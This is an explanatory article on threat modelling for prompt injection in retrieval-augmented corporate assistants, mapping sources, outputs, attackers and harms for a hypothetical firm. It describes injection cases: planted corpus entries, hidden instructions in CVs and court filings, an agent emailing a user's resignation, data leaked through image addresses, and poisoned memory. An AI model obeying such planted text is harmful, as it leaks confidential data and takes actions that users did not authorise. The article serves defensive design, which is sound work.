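# Threat modelling for prompt injection in retrieval-augmented AI assistants

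## Retrieval-augmented assistants and why prompt injection persists

A retrieval-augmented assistant answers questions by searching a collection of documents, its corpus, and giving the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Companies use such assistants so that staff can ask questions in ordinary language about policy manuals, contracts, support tickets and shared drives. Some of those documents come from outsiders, who can write passages that steer the model when the search finds them. A prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the intentions of its developer or user. Security engineers have known about the problem since 2022 and have no general cure for it, so anyone who builds such an assistant needs to use threat modelling to decide which consequences matter most before choosing a design.

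Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the underlying method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. A language model on its own stores what it knows in its parameters, the numbers set during training, so facts are hard to update or trace to a source. To address this, they connected the model to a searchable external index, and the combined system achieved the best results at the time on three open-domain question-answering tasks.

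### One question, from index to answer

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* uses a toy application, small enough to follow in full, that answers questions about people's favourite books.

Before anyone asks a question, an indexing program splits each document into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages on similar subjects lie close together. A database stores the vectors alongside the text. When a user asks which books Sonia Young enjoys, the same embedding model converts the question into a vector, and the database returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. One of them says that Sonia Young liked Sherlock Holmes. The application then combines the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages into the context, which is all the text the model receives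 for this answer. Larger assistants also add memory from earlier conversations and the results of any tools. The model writes "Sherlock Holmes", and the application displays it. In a more capable system, the output may instead contain a tool call, and the application sends the email or runs the database query that the call specifies.

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) represents ordinary text generation as a function $y=f(x)$ from an input $x$ to an output $y$. Retrieval adds passages $z$ as a second input, giving $y=f(x,z)$. The user supplies $x$, but anyone who can write to the corpus can supply part of $z$. The search ranks passages by similarity to the question, regardless of who wrote them.

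Suppose the application in NVIDIA's example fills its corpus from a web form with a free-text field. Instead of a title, someone submits a generic question about reading tastes and an instruction to disregard all other evidence and name *The Divine Comedy*. The generic question places the entry near any real question a user might ask, so the search returns it with the true entry, and the application pastes both into the context. The assistant then names *The Divine Comedy* as Sonia Young's favourite book, and does the same for everyone else. The attack requires no break-in, because the form accepts free text by design.

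### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is direct if the user types it and indirect if an attacker places it in content that the system reads. Direct injection drew attention first. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was told to translate a sentence that contained a contrary instruction. GPT-3 followed the instruction in the sentence, even after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, and within the week strangers were steering a recruitment startup's Twitter bot into absurd and threatening replies. These episodes mostly embarrassed the operator, because the person typing the attack was also the person reading the result.

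Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an attacker can inject prompts without taking part in the conversation. Text on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, could redirect the Bing Chat sidebar when the user asked it about that page. They also listed attacks through an email to an assistant that reads the inbox, a poisoned file in a private document store, and a snippet that the victim copies and pastes. They compared processing retrieved text to executing arbitrary code, which explains why indirect injection is more serious for a company than direct injection. The user asks an innocent question with their own access rights, and a stranger with no access influences what the assistant does next.

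In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV, while the model receives an extra instruction. Real cases have since appeared in the courts. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026) reports that a claimant in Connecticut put white text in his filings asking any AI reader to side with him, and that lawyers in Brazil addressed a line of their petition to the court's AI system, which flagged and blocked it. The Connecticut court said that it did not use AI to review filings, but the claimant had addressed any software that might read them, including the other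 side's.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not transfer

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers had already learned to prevent. A carelessly written web application builds a database query by joining a fixed piece of SQL, the language of database queries, to whatever the visitor typed as a username, followed by a closing quotation mark. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by a command, the username ends early and the database runs the rest as code.

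A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the query with a placeholder where the username belongs, and the database parses that template into a fixed structure before inserting the visitor's text as a value. Because parsing has already finished, nothing in the text can become a command.

Willison hoped language models would offer the same separation, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already had this, and that attacks in the data parameter still worked. Four days after naming prompt injection, Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable answer to prompt injection. By April 2023 he thought "parameterized prompts" would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on then-current architectures.

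Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model has no parsing stage that separates instructions from data. Software breaks the whole context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model predicts the next token from the sequence so far. A marker at the start of a retrieved document is also made of tokens in that sequence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has no such grammar and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they occur.

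Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. They ask how well an ideal observer could tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If the two sources are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

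where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ, from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98 the ideal observer still errs once in a hundred cases. The error vanishes only when there is no overlap at all. At the model's input there plainly is some, because the word "you" gets the same vector in a developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. Deeper in the network each vector also reflects the surrounding text, and there the paper assumes overlap instead of deriving it, which is the step a sceptic should press. The theorem also excludes only perfect prevention. It leaves open how rare failures could become, and it does not cover a system in which a separate program decides whether a tool may run.

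NVIDIA advises developers to sanitise what enters the corpus, as they would against SQL injection, by limiting its length, parsing it and looking for anomalies. This is sound for text with an expected form, such as a book title, but a customer's email has no such form. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

David C would drop the comparison with SQL and use the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case that the company's own automated attacker found. An attacker plants an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and uses its privileges to send the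 user's resignation to the chief executive, which the attacker could not have done directly.

Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making the program check whose authority is behind each request. A language model cannot do this reliably, which is why David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can make attacks less likely to succeed and use ordinary code to limit the damage from those that do, but some risk remains. If a system cannot tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong component, so a design review must be able to reject the feature. Even OpenAI, which sells a browser agent and has a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

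### Training models to rank instructions by source

The best argument for still building defences into the model is that they help a good deal. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024) compared the language model of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed training models to defer to the more privileged source when instructions conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) states the current rule precisely. The order of priority is system, developer, user, tool. The rule starts with the set $\mathcal{B}_0$ of all possible responses and goes down the list. Each role's instructions define a set $\mathcal{C}_i$ of acceptable responses. If $\mathcal{B}_{i-1}$ and $\mathcal{C}_i$ overlap, $\mathcal{B}_i$ is their intersection. Otherwise, the conflicting instruction is ignored and $\mathcal{B}_i = \mathcal{B}_{i-1}$.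 Passages supplied by a search tool have the lowest priority, so a system message that forbids revealing a PIN overrides an instruction in a passage to reveal it.

Read literally, the rule doesn't cover all planted text. A sentence asking the assistant to recommend a particular supplier may not conflict with any higher-priority instruction. The rule would then let the assistant follow it, unless the developer has forbidden instructions in retrieved text altogether. The rule also doesn't cover a passage that only states a falsehood, because the passage contains no instruction to rank.

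Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that revised its attempts after seeing how the target responded. The trained model resisted every attack in OpenAI's fixed internal prompt-injection test, up from 44% before this training. Paid human attackers who could refine their attempts still succeeded on 11.7% of a separate set of instruction-conflict tasks, down from 36.2%. This is real progress, but the protection is still far weaker than what parameterised queries provide against SQL injection.

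Prompt injection may persist partly because of how models identify who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes probes that detect roles inside a model, built from identical passages that differed only in which of five role tags wrapped them. Style and tags activated overlapping internal features, and when the two conflicted, style had the stronger effect. Text in a retrieved document can therefore gain a user's standing by sounding like a user. The application can also give text the wrong role label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives more influence to text with a privileged label, so text wrongly given that label gains influence from the training meant to contain it. Even when the labels and the ranking of instructions are correct, the final answer can fail to comply. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes this failure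 from overlooking an instruction and from misjudging which one takes precedence.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that this kind of training also requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model has to rely on whatever robustness its supplier has achieved. The training can reduce failures, but it cannot guarantee that a particular document will never leak.

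### Starting from assets

Threat modelling helps a team decide which failures it can accept. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces the practice to asking what the team is building, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was any good. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* changes the last question to whether the job was good enough, which suits prompt injection because it has no complete fix. To work out what can go wrong, security engineers consider a standard set of aims that a failure could compromise. Confidentiality means information reaches only people entitled to it. Integrity means only authorised parties can change information or determine what a system does, and availability means the system works when its users need it.

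"Stop prompt injection" is a poor answer to the four questions because it names a technique and no asset. Planted text might make an assistant give the wrong date for an office party, or copy a clause from a confidential contract into a web address that the attacker can read. Under this objective, the two failures are equally bad. If an indexing job ignores access permissions and the assistant shows a salary file to the whole staff, the objective is still met, because no one injected anything. The objective therefore doesn't help a designer decide where to spend a limited budget.

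The objective also makes the security of everything else depend on solving a problem that the NCSC and OpenAI both expect to remain unsolved. "No contract text leaves the company through a link" avoids that dependence, because ordinary code can block the link even when the model fully follows the injected instructions. The broader aim is reasonable for a model developer like OpenAI, which cannot know what each customer keeps in its files but can help all of them by making the model more robust. The company deploying the assistant knows what its files contain, so it can set the narrower objective.

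Greshake and colleagues classified attacks by the threat they pose rather than the technique they use, so that their scheme would survive improvements in technique. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) updates this idea by advising teams to start with assets, not attacks. The assets it lists include sensitive data, the integrity of prompts, the actions an agent takes, and the trust users place in its output. Microsoft warns that teams tend to under-protect abstract assets such as correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage. Its shorter guidance, *Complete AI threat modeling*, also recommends identifying what needs protection before mapping the system as it really runs, including how it builds prompts and where a human must approve an action.

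After naming the assets, Microsoft asks what the system should never do, whatever the benefit. If a team cannot defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people it affects, Microsoft advises rethinking the feature.

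## Mapping the assistant and sorting the threats

Before a team can say what an assistant must never do, it has to know what the assistant can read and what its output can reach. Microsoft advises treating the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary, because assumptions about trust build up there as the code retrieves, transforms and reuses text. It also says that many teams see AI systems fail more often in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. A diagram of components and connections won't show those gaps, so a useful map also records who may do what and which software checks those permissions.

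### An assistant to map

A hypothetical firm of 2,000 staff is planning an internal assistant that any employee can question. It searches a company wiki, which 300 of the staff can edit, and a file store, where each file has its own list of permitted readers. It also searches a support mailbox, which accepts mail from anyone and receives 5,000 messages a month. The assistant shows its answers on a web page that renders links and images. It can send email and issue refunds of up to €200, and it keeps notes from each user's earlier conversations in a memory.

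A support agent might ask whether a customer's return is within policy. The assistant would retrieve the returns page from the wiki, the customer's message from the mailbox and perhaps a contract from the file store, then write an answer and issue the refund. Its context would then hold text from a wiki editor, a stranger and the legal department.

### Drawing the map

The team begins with the sources and records who can write to each one and who may read it. The list of writers should include everyone who can get text into the source by any route, not only people with permission to edit it. MAESTRO's *Worked Example*, a published threat model of a customer-support assistant, shows how easily a team can miss some of them. The knowledge base in that example contains past support tickets, so a customer can put text into the vector database by opening a ticket, without breaking into anything.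 Yet the entry on poisoning the knowledge base names only an insider or an attacker with write access to the document store, and the table of trust zones rates the vector database as highly trusted. A separate table does mention malicious documents as a risk where email enters the system, but the reader has to connect that risk to the knowledge base.

Where permissions vary from file to file, each document needs its own list of readers, rather than one list for the whole store. That list may also need to separate people who can read the document from people who can only receive answers based on it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines protected knowledge as content that may support an answer but that the assistant must not reveal beyond what a policy allows. For example, a manager might be allowed to learn that a planned hire fits the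 budget, but not to see the salaries behind that conclusion.

Most answers draw on several sources at once. Let $W(s)$ be the people who can write to a source $s$, and $R(s)$ the people who may read it. For an answer that draws on sources $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the default rules are

$$W = W(s_1)\cup\dots\cup W(s_n), \qquad R = R(s_1)\cap\dots\cap R(s_n).$$

Adding a source can only enlarge the group that can influence the answer and shrink the group entitled to see it. If the firm's assistant answers a question from the wiki alone, any of 300 editors could have planted something in its evidence. If it also searches the mailbox, anyone with an email account could have done so. The rule for readers is strict, since they must be entitled to see every source used. A policy that lets a document inform an answer without appearing in it would relax that rule.

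Next, the team lists what persists after an answer. The search index is a copy of the documents, so it can keep text that the owner has deleted. In MAESTRO's example, customers who use their legal right to deletion are removed from the customer database, but their data stays in the vector database and can resurface in later answers. Logs hold questions and retrieved passages, so they are a second store of confidential text, with different readers. Anything that enters a conversation may influence what the assistant stores in memory, so an unusually wide range of sources can affect it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reports that the MINJA attack planted records in an agent's memory using only ordinary queries, and that 98.2% of the injections succeeded.

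The team then lists every place the assistant's output goes. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) provides a good checklist. Besides the generated text, it includes error messages and requests to tools, and it lists confidence scores and explanations separately because some attacks depend on them. To display an image on the answer page, the user's browser has to request it from the server named in the image's address, and that server receives the full address. The image is therefore an outbound channel, meaning a route by which data can leave the assistant for someone other than the user.

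Finally, the team marks which component enforces each permission, and when. A developer's instruction telling the model to keep a file private does not count, since the model may fail to follow it. Copies in the index need particular attention. The file store checks permissions when someone opens a file, but a search of the index bypasses the file store, so no check happens unless someone builds another one. If a supplier runs a component the team cannot inspect, the map should record an assumption instead of a check. MAESTRO's example does this for its rented language model, whose parameters the company cannot see or change.

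The firm's map of sources and stores looks like this before anyone has chosen an architecture:

| Source or store | Who can write to it | Who may read it | What checks this |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's question | Any of the 2,000 staff | The user | Staff login |
| Wiki | 300 editors | All staff | Wiki login |
| File store | People with edit rights to the file | The readers listed for the file | File store, when someone opens the file |
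| Support mailbox | Anyone with an email account | Support team | Mail server for readers, nothing for writers |
| Search index | The indexing program, which copies all the above except questions | The readers of the original | Nothing yet |
| Memory | The assistant, during any conversation with that user | That user | Nothing yet |
| Logs | The assistant | Administrators | Administrator login |
| Replies from the mail and payment services | The service's provider | The user who started the action | Nothing yet |

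A second table covers the outputs:

| Output | Who or what receives it | What happens with no further human decision | What checks this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text | The user | The page displays it | Staff login |
| Link | The user, then any website | Nothing until the user clicks | Nothing yet |
| Image | Any web server, then the user | The browser requests it at once | Nothing yet |
| Email | Any address | The mail service sends it | Mail service checks the sending account but not the recipient |
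| Refund | A customer's account | The payment service pays | Payment service rejects anything over €200 |

The cells marked "nothing yet" are the most valuable part of the exercise, because each one is a decision that somebody still has to make. The last row also has a hidden gap, because the payment service limits each refund but not the total, and it does not check whether the firm owes the customer anything. If every message in a month's mail led to one full refund, the firm would pay out €1 million.

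### Attackers by access

Threat models often describe attackers by motive. MAESTRO's example includes a competitor seeking intelligence and a disgruntled employee seeking revenge. Motive helps a team judge how likely an attack is, but it is little help in choosing controls that would work. A competitor and a prankster who both email the support mailbox have the same access, so the same control stops both.

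Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe the ability to write more precisely, dividing it into four capabilities that range from making arbitrary changes down to "contribute", which means adding data without being able to read what is already there. They consider this last capability uniquely common and damaging in AI systems. Someone who controls one component of an input usually holds a weaker capability over the whole. For example, the outside sender has complete control over one email but cannot see the employee's question, so the sender's capability over the whole context is "contribute".

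That is enough for the outside sender to spread a falsehood or trigger a refund. Stealing a document is harder because the sender never sees the answer, and so needs an outbound channel to receive it. The image and the outgoing email on the firm's map both provide one.

A malicious user is an employee, or someone with an employee's stolen login, who types questions and reads the answers directly, so any leaked content appears on the answer page. The attack may not need an injected instruction. Xu and colleagues describe attackers who test whether a particular document is in the corpus by asking questions that depend on it, and others who adapt each question to the last answer to recover as much unknown content as they can. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 16 concern this sort of extraction and 42 concern planting content before the search takes place.

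An insider with edit rights, such as one of the firm's 300 wiki editors, can plant text that everyone trusts. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) compares this attacker's path with an outsider's. The insider can start at the sixth step, the poisoning itself, and skip the five preparatory steps an outsider needs, which include reconnaissance and finding a way in. The paper also covers the unwitting insider, who uploads a compromised document in good faith. In practice, then, more than 300 people can put text into the wiki, because an editor who pastes in a paragraph from a website also pastes in whatever its author put there.

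Suppliers of indexed content have legitimate reasons for writing it. A buyer may save a vendor's brochure to the firm's file store, for example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far such a supplier could steer a purchase in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* An assistant running on GPT-5 could recommend one of three options to a user. The supplier of one option controlled only some text attached to it, and could not see the user's data, change the public facts about the options or gain any permission. The planted text gave generic directions to keep the option in focus, connect it to what the assistant knew about the user, and offer help with the next step. Compared with neutral text, it raised the rate at which users chose the option by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. Language models played the users, so these figures do not predict how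 real buyers would behave. But they show that a supplier can exploit private information without receiving it, because the assistant does the personalising.

The provider of a connected service, such as the firm's payment company, can read whatever the assistant sends it and write to the assistant's context through its replies. A malicious provider therefore needs no separate outbound channel. Chu describes tool servers that look legitimate to the agent but whose tool descriptions contain hidden instructions that lead the agent to hand over sensitive data.

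### Where the harm appears

Once the team has written down the sources, outputs and attackers, it can list the threats and sort them by outcome. If someone learns something from a document they were not entitled to read, the threat belongs under document confidentiality. If an unauthorised party determines what the user is told, it belongs under answer integrity. If another program does something that no authorised person wanted, it belongs under connected systems. The team records the attack route, such as an email or a wiki edit, in a separate column.

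Sorting threats by harm groups together attacks whose success can be tested in the same way. A team can test whether documents stay confidential by checking what outsiders received, but to test whether answers are sound, it has to compare them with what the assistant would have written without the attacker's text. Unwanted actions, such as refunds, need a separate test because neither of these checks would reveal them.

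Chu's survey criticises lists organised by attack type because they group together attacks that need controls in different components, so a designer cannot tell from them where a control should go. A list organised by harm has the same weakness. Knowing that a contract clause reached a stranger does not tell the designer whether to fix the index, the memory or the answer page. The two tables and the list therefore need to be used together. The team uses the harm to identify what to protect, then traces it back across the map to find where a check could interrupt it. Chu also offers a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent has no power to detect an attack confined to another, which is a good reason to trace the whole route. The theorem concerns only detection, however, and a page that blocks outside images can contain a leak without detecting anything.

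The row for each threat should also record how many questions it affects. Xu and colleagues distinguish attacks on a known set of questions from attacks on a family of future ones, such as everything staff might ask about one supplier. In their survey, 31 of 64 attack papers address the broader kind, compared with 2 of 56 defence papers. A test with a few fixed questions could miss such an attack.

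### Hard cases

When an attack seems to fit several classes, the team can sort it by imagining it with one consequence removed and checking whether anyone is still worse off.

Suppose planted text leads the assistant to tell an employee that a password has expired and to link to a fake login page. This is a failure of answer integrity, because the harm comes from what the employee believes. At this point the attacker has learned nothing, and the browser has only displayed a link, as it does for legitimate answers. If the employee then types the password, the attacker learns a secret. That secret came from the employee and not from the corpus, so a filter that looked for confidential text in the answer would have found none.

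A link that carries data out belongs under confidentiality. The assistant might give an entirely correct answer that ends with an image whose address contains a clause from a contract. When the browser requests the image, the attacker's server receives the clause. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* describes such a case, in which a web page leads a model to insert an image that gives away a private conversation. An ordinary link sends the data only when the user clicks it, so the attacker must also tempt the user. This is still a threat to confidentiality, because the temptation is a step in getting the data out, and the user would lose nothing if the address contained no data. "Malicious links" would make a poor category because it would combine these links with phishing links, which use the same feature of the answer page but do a different kind of harm.

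A poisoned memory entry causes harm only when the assistant later uses it. For example, an email might cause the assistant to store a note that a supplier has changed its bank details, and weeks later the assistant might repeat the false details to someone in accounts. Another email could plant a note to copy certain emails to an outside address. The team should therefore list each threat by the harm the note would cause, and record memory as part of the route. The map should still show memory as a separate store, because deleting the original email does not delete the note.

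When a planted document makes the assistant refuse to answer, the refusal counts as a failure of answer integrity, which also covers what an answer omits. If a supplier's document makes the assistant decline every question about that supplier's safety record, an outsider has decided what the staff can find out. Xu and colleagues instead put such attacks under availability, with other attacks that deny service, and their survey includes two examples, Blocker and MutedRAG. There is a good argument for that choice, because an employee who reads "I can't help with that" has not necessarily been deceived. A flood of questions that takes the whole service offline is not a failure of answer integrity, and the team should list it as an ordinary availability threat outside the three classes.

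A person may also act on the assistant's answer. If the assistant falsely tells a support agent that a customer has returned a product, and the agent then issues a refund by hand, the failure is in the answer, since the payment service has carried out an authorised person's decision. A rule barring the assistant from issuing refunds would have prevented the loss only if the assistant had issued the refund itself.

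One attack can also cause all three harms. An email to the firm's support mailbox might lead the assistant to refund €200, send a confidential price list to the sender and tell the support agent that the customer's identity has been verified. Preventing one of these doesn't prevent the other two, so the team enters three threats that share a route. If it entered only "prompt injection by email", it might block refunds and mark the threat as solved while the assistant could still send out the price list.

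### How existing schemes divide the same threats

Many security teams already use a scheme for listing threats. STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, whose 2025 edition classifies attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, which Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe as a catalogue of attack steps and common techniques for each. MAESTRO divides an AI agent into seven layers, from the underlying model to the people and services around it. OWASP, a foundation known for its rankings of software risks, maintains one list for agents and another for applications that use language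 models, and it has announced a new edition of the second list (OWASP, 2026).

The table shows where each harm would go. Several placements are matters of judgement, since only a few of the schemes were designed to classify harm.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Someone learned something | The user was misled | Another system acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Kind of violation | Information disclosure | Tampering or spoofing | Elevation of privilege |
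| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacker's goal | Privacy compromise | Integrity violation | Integrity violation or misuse |
| MITRE ATLAS | Step in the attack | Exfiltration | Impact | Impact |
| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | Several layers | Several layers | Several layers |
| OWASP list for LLM applications | Causes and harms together | Sensitive information disclosure | Misinformation | Excessive agency |
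| OWASP list for agentic applications | Ways an agent fails | Agent goal hijack | Agent goal hijack or human-agent trust exploitation | Agent goal hijack |

STRIDE works well with a map, because a team can check each component and data flow against its six threat categories. Leaks fall clearly under information disclosure. Planted text is harder to classify. A stranger who emails the support mailbox makes no unauthorised change to stored data, because the mailbox exists to receive such messages. A team that defines tampering as an unauthorised change will therefore find no problem there, and has to apply the term to the assistant's answer instead.

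Xu and colleagues use the classes of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which separate leaks just as well but combine the other two harms. Their integrity class covers attacks that make a system "produce, retrieve, or act on attacker-chosen content", so a false statement about the returns policy and an unwanted refund would share a label. Xu and colleagues recognise the difference separately, by noting that any of their objectives can escalate into an unsafe action. NIST's goals raise much the same difficulty, because an integrity violation can be either a wrong answer or a hijacked tool.

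Ward and Harguess model an enterprise assistant much like the invented firm's. They use ATLAS and OWASP's list to identify threats, and build one threat model for disclosure of sensitive information and another for poisoning. Because disclosure is a harm and poisoning is a method, the same threat can fall under both, and they note that poisoning can enable persistent leaks. A planted document that makes the assistant send out a contract belongs in both models. The overlap matters little with only two models, but a team that scores and ranks dozens of threats could count this one twice.

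OWASP's list for language-model applications is closer to the three-way division than it first appears. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 edition ranks sensitive information disclosure second, defining it as the exposure of confidential data through an unauthorised channel. Excessive agency, in third, covers damaging actions in response to unexpected or manipulated model output. Prompt injection ranks first, although it is a route that can lead to either of the other two, so a team working down the list in order would begin with an entry that names no asset.

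The 2026 entry for misinformation combines two harms, covering false output that is credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* had distinguished output that passes to other systems from excessive reliance on its accuracy. The new definition is broader because, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains, a wrong answer in a chain of automated steps often becomes a wrong action, so the same model error can produce both harms. The remedies still differ. A citation that an employee can check may expose a false statement about the refund policy, but it cannot help when the payment service receives the instruction directly.

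Images can leak data when a page renderer automatically fetches outside resources. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition puts such renderers under improper output handling, which has dropped to tenth and last place. A team that reads only the entry on sensitive information could overlook the image row in the firm's table of outputs.

According to Invicti, OWASP's list for language-model applications treats the model as a component of a larger program, while its agentic list, first published in December 2025, covers a model that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and triggers further events. The firm's assistant needs both lists because it answers questions from documents and pays refunds. The agentic list combines the three harms more than the application list does. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes its first category, agent goal hijack, as manipulation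 that leads to stolen data, altered outputs or hijacked workflows. Another category, memory and context poisoning, is a route of attack rather than a harm. Human-agent trust exploitation comes closest to a separate class for misleading the user, since Auth0 defines it as using an agent's persuasive and humanlike qualities to manipulate people into unsafe actions.

OWASP has published mappings from its 2026 list to NIST's frameworks, ATLAS and the agentic list. A team can use these to translate between labels, but not to separate harms that share a category in both the 2026 list and the list or framework it is mapped to. A team that already has a threat register can keep its labels, add a column for the harm and split any row that covers more than one harm.

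That column matters most for MAESTRO, because its layers describe where a weakness lies. In its worked example, data leaks appear under data operations when one customer's search retrieves another's documents, and under the agent ecosystem when the link to the customer database exposes records. Phishing through the assistant's answers also appears under the agent ecosystem, although it causes a quite different harm. The layers are much better at showing how an attack travels. In one entry, a poisoned document passes from the data layer into the model, which then gives the customer dangerous instructions. The same document suppresses the warning that would have sent the answer to a human reviewer.

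## Protecting document confidentiality

An assistant can breach a document's confidentiality in two ways. It can show the document to a user who is not allowed to read it, as when a warehouse worker asks about pay and the answer quotes the salary file. It can also pass the document to an outsider while working for a user who is allowed to read it. Checking the user's permissions would prevent only the first kind of leak, because in the second the user is entitled to the information.

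### Checking what the user may read

The assistant can keep the salary file from the warehouse worker by filtering by permission before retrieval. When the indexing program adds a file to the search index, it copies the file's list of permitted readers onto every passage. When an employee asks a question, the assistant takes their identity from the staff login, looks up their groups, and searches only the passages whose lists include the employee or one of those groups. The salary file never enters the model's context when the warehouse worker asks a question, so no wording of the question can make the model reveal it.

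If the assistant instead searches all files and removes forbidden passages before the model receives them, the file stays confidential, but the answers get worse. The ten best matches may all come from files the employee cannot open, so the model receives no passages, even though the eleventh match would have answered the question.

Giving the model all ten passages and telling it what to withhold is far weaker. *SD-RAG* (Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) tested this kind of setup with two small models. On average, the answers respected only half of the relevant restrictions, even when the user attempted no attack.

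Developers can easily undo a permission filter by accident. The simplest way to connect the firm's assistant to its file store is through a service account, a login that belongs to a program instead of a person, with permission to read every file. The file store then checks the service account's permissions whenever the assistant opens a file, so the check passes no matter who asked. This makes the assistant a confused deputy that any of the 2,000 staff can use to read files they aren't allowed to open, even without prompt injection. The indexing program needs broad access because it copies every file, but the component that answers questions should search with the identity of the employee who asked.

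Copied permission lists also go out of date. If the index updates every night and someone leaves the payroll team at nine in the morning, the assistant will treat her as a permitted reader for the rest of the day. It can close most of this gap by checking in the file store, just before it builds the context, whether she may still open the files behind the few passages it found. Memory is harder to correct, because a note the assistant wrote from the salary file in March isn't linked to the file's current permissions unless the developers stored that link.

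Even an up-to-date permission list can give the wrong people access. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* relays Microsoft's statement that its workplace assistant, Copilot, reads only what the user already has permission to view. The article explains that an employee might still find a redundancy plan because of outdated sharing settings, public links, or groups with too many members. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, says there have been many cases of agents revealing material information to the wrong employees, though he gives no count. He points out that companies built their permission systems for humans, assuming that enough friction would deter the overly curious. A file that everyone could open was fairly safe while nobody knew where to look, but an assistant that searches by meaning removes that protection.

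Bargury concludes that companies should concentrate on detecting exposures, because keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is a game of "Whac-a-Mole". Detection is useful, but it comes after the employee has read the plan. The firm can make limiting the agent's access manageable by starting with the few files whose disclosure would do the most damage, and comparing who can open each one with who needs to.

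Confidential data can leak even when every permission check works correctly, because the checks don't cover where the answer is sent. Suppose the head of support, who is allowed to read the salary file because she sets her team's pay, asks how a proposed raise compares with current salaries. The search finds the salary file and an email that a stranger sent to the support mailbox, worded to resemble questions about pay. She is allowed to read both, so the filter admits both. The email contains an instruction to put the salary figures in the address of an image on the stranger's server. The model follows it, and her browser sends the figures to that server when it requests the image.

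### Who may receive an output

The objective therefore has to cover recipients. The previous section gave a default rule for the sources behind an answer, and the same rule applies to everything else in the context, including memory and tool results. Let $C$ be the set of items in the context, $R(c)$ the people who may read item $c$, and $D(o)$ everyone who receives the output $o$ by any route. The objective is

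$$D(o) \subseteq \bigcap_{c \in C} R(c).$$

An output may be shown only to readers who are permitted to see everything in the context used to produce it.

Suppose only five people in human resources and the head of support may read a firm's salary file, while all 2,000 staff may read the wiki page on pay bands. If both documents are in the assistant's context, their permissions allow only those six people to receive the output. The assistant may show the answer to the head of support or email it to someone in human resources, but it may not email it to a support team leader, who can read only the wiki page, or to an outside address. If the context holds only the wiki page, the assistant may email the team leader but still not the outside address, because the wiki is for staff. Putting the answer in an image address counts as sending it to whoever runs the image's server.

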